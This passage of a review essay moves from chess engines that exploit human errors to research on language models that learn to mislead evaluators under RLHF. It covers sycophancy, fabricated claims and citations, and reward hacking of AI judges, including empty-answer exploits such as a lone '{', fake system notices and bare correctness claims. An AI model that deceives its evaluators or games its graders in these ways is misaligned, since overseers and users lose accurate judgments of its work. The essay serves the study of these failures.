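Suppose the limit is 10 visits, and 7 have gone to a natural-looking capture that loses and 3 to a quiet move that wins for the opponent. An ordinary search would soon give nearly all further visits to the quiet move and estimate the engine's chance of winning at close to zero. Search-contempt keeps giving 70 percent of them to the capture, so it estimates that chance at 70 percent. In effect, the program models the opponent as someone who judges by a brief look, while still using the full search to choose the engine's own moves.

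Joshi compared the two searches in games against a fixed opponent, where the engine started without its queen. The number of nodes is the number of positions searched before each move.

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The ordinary search played better as it was given more nodes, up to 800, and then got worse because it found the refutations of its own tricks and returned to normal engine play. Extra computation kept helping when the opponent's replies were frozen. Joshi does not identify the fixed opponent or say how many games each percentage is based on, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the Leela team had already limited the search to about 800 nodes at queen odds for the same reason. When the team adopted search-contempt, its bots gained about 150 rating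 points against people online.

Joshi's games without odds show that trying to exploit a shallow opponent can lead an engine to play bad moves. He had the engine play itself with a limit of 5 visits. In one game, it passed over a sound move and pushed a pawn because the network's initial evaluation of the resulting position was level. The true value was about −0.82, on a scale from −1 for a lost position to 1 for a won one. The pawn move works only if the opponent relies on the initial evaluation and searches no further. Joshi thinks such games could be useful in training because they expose positions that a network misjudges.

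### Training against an imitation of human play

Before search-contempt, the Leela developers had already given the engine more specific information about human mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained an existing network further on knight-odds games between the earlier version of Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human players. The resulting networks no longer needed contempt to recognise which positions were likely to cause trouble, and they could find reasonable moves after examining fewer positions.

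The new network then played 18 games on the website Lichess against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, at 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. Playing without a knight, it won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. A version of Komodo had the best earlier results against grandmasters under these conditions, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. The Lenderman match was unofficial and involved only one opponent, but the difference is large.

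The imitation player stood in for people during training, much as a reward model does. The network could have learned to exploit quirks of the imitation that no human shares, but its score against Lenderman shows that much of what it learned also worked against a real person. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that the training used a model of human players in general and suggests that an engine could improve by studying its particular opponent's past games.

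According to that post, playing the bot "feels like playing chess while tired". It also collects results from thousands of online games, but these probably overstate Leela's strength, according to the post, because people who start winning may stop playing or choose a harder handicap, and many copy the bot's fast pace. One commenter added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and they can ask for another immediately.

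Prize events offer a stricter test. In March 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive games of blitz, a fast form of chess. Leela gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, mostly at three minutes per player. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Strong players played more than 400 games at this slower pace, and several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and said that earlier practice against the queen-odds bots had helped.

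Leela often steered these games into closed positions, where locked pawns made it hard to find a way to win without giving back material. Players who were only about a piece ahead in the ending often failed to win. Contempt encourages wild tactics, where the opponent has to calculate many captures, but in these games the opponent had to find a plan instead. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average.

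More thinking time helps the human players considerably. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance was over 100 rating points higher at the faster pace, though part of the difference may come from the experience players had gained by the time they switched. The gap was larger when Leela started without a rook. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2909. At an event in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela still moved at blitz speed, but players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of 2321.

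The gap of almost 600 points is somewhat larger than the 500 or so that usually separates the quality of blitz and slow play. The comparison is rough because the two groups of opponents were very different, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose official ratings may have lagged behind their strength. Still, it suggests that people could avoid many of the errors Leela exploits if they had more time. Leela's wins in Jerusalem came from deep complications that masters can usually work out if they have long enough, and the five players who beat it found ways to simplify. All five had accuracy scores of at least 97 percent in their wins, while some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 percent.

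### Where the analogy breaks down

These engines can find positions where people err and use them to win games they ought to lose, but their designers gave them a model of the opponent's errors. In contempt, the model is a rating gap that the user enters. In search-contempt, it is a limit on how far the opponent looks ahead. The odds networks learned theirs from games against an imitation of human play. An RLHF policy starts without such a model and has to find its evaluators' errors by chance.

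The odds networks are the closest chess example of this problem, because they learned which human weaknesses to exploit from the results of games, without anyone listing them. However, their developers chose the training opponent to produce an engine that beats people, whereas developers who collect human ratings want work that deserves high ratings.

A chess player errs in choosing a move, while an evaluator errs in grading someone else's work, so their errors add up differently. If a player made a serious mistake on 2 percent of moves, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting through 70 moves without one would be only about 24 percent. An engine can keep setting problems until the player makes one. An evaluator who gives a single verdict on each output, with the same error rate, would approve 2 percent of wrong outputs. Evaluation is more like a chess game if the evaluator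 has to approve a long series of steps and one wrong approval is enough to do harm.

The rules of chess also determine the result objectively, so a player who saves a lost game with a swindle has really saved it, and an engine gains nothing from a position that only looks won. The robot hand, by contrast, earned reward for appearing to hold the object. Chess is therefore good evidence that an optimizer can learn where people err, but much weaker evidence that it will learn this when people's verdicts are the reward.

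### Taking advice from a deceptive chess player

Chess more closely resembles evaluation when a weak player has to judge advice from stronger ones. Miller and colleagues proposed training two kinds of chess adviser, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose. The player would not know which kind they had. A deceptive adviser that suggested obvious blunders would soon lose the player's trust, so it would have to steer the game towards positions where bad moves look good and the damage appears only several moves later. They argue that this takes knowledge of human psychology as well as chess, because whether a move looks good depends on the player. An honest adviser would also have difficulty earning trust, since the best move may look strange and a deceptive adviser can say anything an honest one can.

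In the first game of a small experiment called *Deception Chess* (2023), a player named Alex played a chess program with help from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex won, but he then gave a 70 percent chance that one of the deceivers, Aphyer, was the honest adviser.

Aphyer had planned to give good advice at first and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended before Aphyer had much opportunity. At one point the honest adviser recommended a queen move, and Aphyer invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex chose a safer move. Engine analysis later showed that the worry was justified, so the attempted sabotage had saved Alex from a serious mistake.

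Alex judged each suggested move on its merits and paid less attention to who was honest. He avoided positions that seemed risky, even when the advisers strongly recommended them. This protected him from complications he could not assess, but suspicion also led to a false negative, the rejection of a good move. Near the end, the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning ending, but everyone distrusted the sacrifice and Alex played something else.

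The second game went worse for the player, Max, who was new to chess. His three advisers were all rated about 1900, and again two were deceptive. Max was Black, and his queen was under attack when one of the deceptive advisers urged him to capture a rook instead of saving the queen. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max was running short of time and took the rook immediately. He lost his queen on the next move and the game 11 moves later.

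The wider gap in skill made it harder for Max to check the advice. The advisers could discuss little beyond the next move or two, so they relied on general principles, and the honest adviser struggled to show why his were the right ones to apply. But Max was also confused by chess notation and had not realised that there were two deceivers. The organiser ran only two games, and they differed in the player, the advisers and the opposing program, so nobody can tell how much of Max's defeat was due to the gap in skill.

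## Did training on human feedback make a model better at misleading people?

The deceptive chess advisers misled the player because the organiser had asked them to. The often-cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary training made models better at misleading real evaluators, although nobody had asked for this. Other researchers later found serious faults in the code for its experiment.

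### What evaluators tend to misjudge

In an earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or technical language. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially when the answers were assertive.

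Complicated wording had a different effect. Answers that people found complex tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.53 (compared with 0.68 for assertiveness). But the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers. Complicated wording may have impressed people, but there is no sign here that it hid mistakes. The study varied only the wording, so it provides little evidence about complicated reasoning.

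Evaluators also sometimes reward sycophancy, which means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and produced two kinds of reply to each, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to recognise. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 percent of the time. The researchers had made the test demanding by picking each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

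Sharma and colleagues found that optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes without correcting them. When they used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers from another model, this behavior became less common. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning.

More recent work suggests that evaluators favor agreement less strongly than many people assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

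The exceptions depended on who was judging. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers, but −2.3 points in a collection from annotators in five countries. One of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

### Three rewards and two tasks

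Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward depends on whether an output is correct. The human reward depends on whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human one. The policy learns only from the training reward, so it can fool people only if what it learns also works on them.

In the question-answering task, which used the QuALITY dataset, the model received a question about a long passage, along with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide.

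The researchers trained the model separately on two reward models. The task-specific one predicted human verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and the general one predicted Chatbot Arena votes.

The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems to solve in Python. A program was correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people evaluated programs. People mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore gave the model a point during training if its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

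The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and had first learned to imitate example answers. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions per dataset to compare each model before and after reinforcement learning. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the passages and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers screened out recruits who were careless or agreed with the model blindly. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

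| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three setups. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance, although "not sure" answers counted as rejections.

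Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the rate could have changed because the model failed on different questions, even if it had become no more convincing. The model also didn't choose its questions, so the experiment concerns how a model shapes its outputs and can't show whether one would seek out situations that are hard to judge.

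The result held for most evaluators. Error rates rose for 71 percent of them on passages with the task-specific reward, 76 percent on passages with the general one, and 90 percent on programs. The evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on passages from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

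### How the outputs became more convincing

Before training, the model often argued for a wrong answer so badly that evaluators noticed. It might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with its conclusion. After training, it still invented evidence and quoted selectively, but the evidence supported its answer and it defended the same answer throughout. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

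Of the work in the experiment, the programs come closest to being hard to judge because of their complexity. After training, the model's wrong programs contained fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that each do one job. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program's branches and loops.

On one problem, the earlier version of the model put the main logic of its program in a single function called "check", and evaluators quickly found the mistake there. The later version wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper functions. Evaluators could not follow the logic, so they relied on tests of their own, and the program passed all of them. But it passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests for that problem, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier version's program.

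After training on human feedback, the model repeatedly wrote wrong programs that could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas its wrong programs from before this training typically failed the first test. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and its remaining errors were ones a quick check would miss.

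Training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, which explains why they also passed the evaluators' simple tests. The reward depended only on the results of two tests, so a tangled program received the same reward as a clear one that passed them. The code became harder to read, perhaps because the policy added special cases until simple inputs worked, or because it drifted away from the tidy human solutions it had first imitated. Either way, training did not reward the code for being hard to judge. It would have done so only if the developers had then trained the policy on the evaluators' verdicts.

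### Training on the truth, and probes

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward, giving a point only for a correct answer or for a program that passed every test. They had people evaluate 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the passages, the reward didn't depend on how well the model argued, and its weak arguments often left evaluators unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore explains the main result.

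The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. An earlier team had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write vulnerable code when its prompt contained a trigger. That team built its probe from two short exchanges in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the model's activity in one exchange from its activity in the other gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity behind a new output lies along it.

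The probe scored 99.3 percent on the sleeper agent. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On the model trained with the two easy tests, the probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network and reported the best of many configurations.

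They take this result as a warning that detectors tested on deliberately corrupted models may fail on models that became misleading by accident. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, adds that the result shows only that a probe failed to transfer from one case to another, and that a different probe might still find a signal in the model. There may also have been little to find. The sleeper agent switched to bad code in response to a trigger, whereas a model that is weak at programming may not detect that its program is wrong.

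### What the code review found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the question-answering part of the experiment with the general reward, as a first step toward building on it. As before, reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But the trained models had stopped choosing between the answers, and in each run about 98 percent of their answers were the same letter. The published starting model already answered "B" 88.5 percent of the time.

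Looking for a cause, they found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, though the model could have read more than eight times as much. They used GPT-4o, a stronger language model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. In the great majority of cases, the stories didn't.

The reward models had even less information. During training they received the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it against the story.

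Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup by using a newer model that could read longer texts, giving the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, and having the policy reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 49 to 72 percent. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52 to about 50 percent, on questions where guessing scores 50 percent.

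The repair changed several things at once, so they ran another version that kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the story for the policy and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy was far lower than with the full story, but it did not fall during training as it had in the original. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but some of the original pattern depended on the older model or its prompts.

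The repaired judge also had help that a hurried person would lack. It was told that an automatic checker had compared every quotation with the story, and that it should not trust any that failed to match. This would have made invented quotations, one of the original model's main ways of persuading, much less useful.

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code limited both problem descriptions and solutions to 384 tokens, which cut off part of the description in about 30 percent of cases. Chandna and colleagues think this may have contributed to the dense, complicated programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. They didn't retrain the programming model to test this.

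They also did not repeat the human study or repair the version with the task-specific reward, though they expect that version to have the same problem because its reward model lacked the story too. Each repaired run took eight specialised processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training leads models to act on it.

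### Was the setup realistic?

In their reply, Wen and colleagues defended both features of the setup. They said that popular training software commonly shortens long texts, and that companies with smaller computing budgets than the largest laboratories may still have to do so. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article, as earlier research on weak supervision had done. They also said that intention is a matter of degree, and maintained that the model's misleading behaviour was unintended.

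Hiding the story from the reward model is easier to defend than hiding it from the policy, the model that has to answer the question. A human evaluator who has three minutes to judge an answer about a story that takes fifteen minutes to read has to rely heavily on the argument. But the evaluator's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the policy. And according to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in the earlier research had other information to help them, which the reward model did not.

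There is also a disagreement about whether the original paper disclosed these restrictions. Chandna and colleagues say it never mentions them. An appendix table does leave the story out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it. A reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand. The paper presented its setup as standard practice, whereas the reply calls it a "model organism", the usual term for a model that researchers build to study a particular fault.

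### How much of the result survives?

Nobody has found a fault in the measurements of the evaluators. People who were paid to be right, and who didn't know which version they were judging, accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. A policy can therefore learn from an automatic reward to produce errors that real people miss. But the question-answering results no longer show that this happens when developers train a model competently.

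The missing story probably did more than add noise. A policy that lacks the information it needs to be right can gain reward only by being more persuasive, whatever its developers want. This is an inference from the setup, but the accept-or-reject model makes it more precise. If a policy turns one wrong answer into a correct one, its expected reward rises by

1 − FNR − FPR

The average reward a model gains by replacing a wrong answer with a correct one is the gap between how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often the judge accepts wrong ones. The gain is 0.7 points if the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and zero if the judge accepts 60 percent of both. Cutting the policy's text made the right answer harder to find, and withholding the story from the reward model meant that finding it added little reward.

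The control experiment is weak evidence about whether the reward model or the policy's missing text mattered more. Accuracy on the passages rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. The paper doesn't specify whether this experiment used the same shortened stories. If it did, the policy could still improve without the full text, perhaps by using regularities in how the wrong options were written. The reward model would then be a larger part of the problem than the missing text.

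The programming result is more convincing, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward was designed to resemble what evaluators do. But only ten evaluators took part, and the difference between their error rates before and after the model's training was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reward also relied on a deliberately easy test, so the result applies most directly to developers who check code with a few simple tests.

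In realistic training, a model may also have the full problem and still be unable to solve it, and can then gain mainly by persuading the evaluator. The accept-or-reject model implies that this matters less for policies that are usually right. The models in this experiment performed close to chance on the passages. Today's models are far more capable, so the same training tasks would probably give them less incentive to persuade, and harder tasks would give them more.

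### Later studies with human participants

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, later trained a shopping assistant that could see a table of each product's features. Customers could not see the table and had to ask. The training feedback came from another language model, which played a customer and rated the conversation before finding out whether the purchase was suitable. In a simplified example, a customer needed an 8K television. None of the three televisions available was 8K, but the assistant said that two were.

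The researchers then recruited 200 people to use either this assistant or one that had learned from ratings given after the outcome was known. People rated the first assistant 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation, but 2.65 once they learned what they had bought. The second assistant's rating hardly changed (from 3.69 to 3.71). People wanted to return the product in 64 percent of purchases made with the first assistant, compared with 23 percent for the second.

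*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a shopping test. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of the assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but the assistant also made more unverified claims and more often misled with statements that were literally true. The test avoids one of the main objections to the earlier experiment. The assistant usually had the information it needed to answer honestly, and it misled people anyway because the judge couldn't check its answers. However, a model supplied the ratings, so the test does not show what happens when humans give the feedback in training. The researchers also designed the task so that customers could not look anything up.

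The largest study with real people made persuasion the explicit goal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of 76,977 British adults before and after they talked politics with language models. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict opinion change, and used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this moved people's opinions a further 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of the models' claims that were accurate by 2.22 points.

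The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion best. The most persuasive combinations of model and method produced about 22 per conversation, nearly 30 percent of them inaccurate. The inaccuracy itself does not seem to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A person could hardly check 22 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes, but the study did not test whether this is why the claims were persuasive.

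That study chose among the models' replies without changing the models' weights. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model only for changing a listener's belief. In one test with a listener set up to be stubborn, the model went from about one fabricated claim per conversation to more than six.

The same problem is likely with invented references, because a fake citation looks real to anyone who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi compared open models before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Fabrication rose from 4.8 to 56.7 percent, and asking for sources raised it sharply only in the post-trained models. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it did not. The models may have learned to do what users ask, including supplying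 references they don't have, rather than to mislead evaluators. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed with it.

Evaluators may need to see the correct answers to learn which models mislead them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by having people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answers. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant that was always right 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 48 percent, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.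 Annotators who rate outputs without ever learning the right answers similarly lack this feedback.

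## Which of a judge's weaknesses does training find?

A judge can have dozens of weaknesses, but a policy often exploits only one or two of them. Training can reinforce a flawed kind of answer only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. For example, a judge might approve any answer that consists of a single bracket, but this weakness does no harm if the policy never writes such an answer.

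Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge accepts it

If a pattern appears in 2 percent of a policy's answers and the judge accepts it half the time, its exposure is 1 percent. In a batch of 256 answers, the pattern earns a reward about 2.6 times on average.

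### Why a rare success can have a large effect

The policy in this study learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a common way of training models to reason. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge gives each a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then works out each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

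Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six, each has an advantage of about 0.5. If the judge accepts all eight or none, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including false positives, because its formula has no term for whether an answer was correct. On a hard prompt, where honest attempts usually fail, a wrong answer may be the only one in its group that the judge accepts, and so cause a large update.

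### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Its only reward came from an AI judge that compared the model's answer with the correct one. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, nearly all known to fool such judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", a fake system notice and a bare assurance that the answer is correct. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each kind on 471 problems.

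Only 19 of the 174,760 answers the policy wrote by itself matched any of the patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with answers that fit the patterns. Each pattern replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. A pattern could therefore be common in one version and rare in another, while the judge's response to it stayed the same.

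They then did 36 training runs with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited if the share of outputs that fitted it, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false positive rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

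The patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, which is a lot. In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, with a combined share of 3 to 3.8 percent. They chose each pair so that the policy produced one more often and the judge accepted the other more often. Two of these runs had the following figures:

| Judge | Pattern | Share of policy's answers | Judge accepts | Expected rewards per 256 answers | Exploited first |
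|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of correctness with an empty explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. It also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin, since doubling a pattern's exposure cut the time to exploitation by about half. In the main runs, a pattern received between 234 and 804 rewards before it met the researchers' definition of exploitation.

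Training can still move to the judge's worst weakness later. Once "{" filled most of the groups, the judge was accepting about 69 percent of answers, so "{" no longer did better than average. "Thought process:" did, because the judge accepted it 86 percent of the time, and it had replaced "{" by the end of both runs with this pair.

The researchers also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In two, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy first exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy moved to another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

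### Hard problems make exploits more valuable

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted the patterns equally often in both sets, 14.7 percent of the time, but the advantage of each accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

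Training makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 61 percent of the time. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21 percent of all answers to hard problems, so they would accept the pattern 40 percentage points more often than the average answer. They accepted about 64 percent of answers to easy problems, so there they would accept the pattern slightly less often than average. Similarly, in the accept-or-reject model, obscurity benefits an agent that is usually wrong.

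The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But Gupta and Joshi report a similar tendency among policies that could overwrite the program evaluating them. Hacking succeeded most easily where legitimate reward was scarce.

### Accurate judges can be easy to exploit

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, one judge was a fine-tuned version of another. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9 percent, compared with 93.3), but it accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

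A judge can be both accurate and hard to exploit. xVerify was 98.5 percent accurate, almost never accepted any of the patterns, and held up in every run. An accuracy test on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a judge handles strange ones, because it contains so few of them. Larger models can have the same weakness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7 percent of problems even though it was given the correct answer.

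### What the seeded experiment leaves open

The policy did not exploit the judge in the three control runs without seeding. In a separate unseeded run, it produced the patterns only 5 times in 76,800 answers. The main experiment therefore shows which of several available exploits a policy will use first, but not how a policy comes to produce them. It used one small policy trained for 300 steps, and all 12 runs that showed exploitation started from the same three fine-tuned versions. The researchers also looked only for patterns they already knew, and a more capable policy might find others.

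In other experiments, policies have found such weaknesses without seeding. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94 percent of outputs became "Thought Process:", and an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a Google DeepMind study of debate, a model trained without an opponent also exploited its judge. No one has tested whether exposure would have predicted these cases.

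None of the 14 patterns is complex, and a person would reject most of them at a glance.

### Flaws that accompany good work

A policy is more likely to find a judge's flaw if the feature the judge wrongly rewards already appears in good answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes eight runs in which researchers gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a rigid format or self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six runs, after 68 to 478 steps. Exploitation began sooner when the feature had been at least as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones early in training. It began last in a run that rewarded self-praise, where the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones.

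How easily the policy could produce a feature also mattered. When prompted directly, it produced the rigid format 66 percent of the time and the other features at least 95 percent of the time. After the policy found the bonus for the format, its use of the format grew more slowly than its use of other features. These patterns are only suggestive because they come from a handful of runs.

Egashira and colleagues found something similar when they tested many short phrases as triggers for a faulty arithmetic checker. Some phrases were rare at first but tended to appear in correct answers. Training rewarded those answers anyway, so the phrases became common enough for the checker's error to take effect, and progress stalled. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers became rarer still and did no damage. Their earlier results with single words fit this pattern, since "Certainly" came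 before correct arithmetic and "python" came with invented outputs.

This may matter for complex work. If difficult problems often need long answers, a policy will learn for good reasons to write many of them, and a judge could miss mistakes in those answers. This is an inference, since none of these triggers involved complicated reasoning.

### Random errors and errors the policy can't trigger

Random errors, which a policy can't learn to trigger, often do limited damage. Gupta and Joshi report that a model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent after training with correct rewards. Even with that many flips, correct answers still earn more on average, because they are rewarded on 60 percent of the questions and wrong answers on only 40 percent. Errors can do more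 damage when they are scattered across individual rewards instead of whole questions. In another study, flipping 10 percent of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Some errors are systematic but tied to a particular problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such errors in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on other problems, and that the false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. One likely reason is that when a wrong program passes one problem's tests, the policy learns little about how to pass another's.

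False negatives can also shape what a policy does. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected correct answers if they were in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both still improved at arithmetic, though more slowly.

The same researchers found that a lower false positive rate at the start of training can lead to a worse result. One checker accepted answers that were somewhat too high or too low. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it began with fewer false positives, but it did more damage, apparently by pushing the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

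Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and one family of models. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

### Subtler mistakes by AI judges

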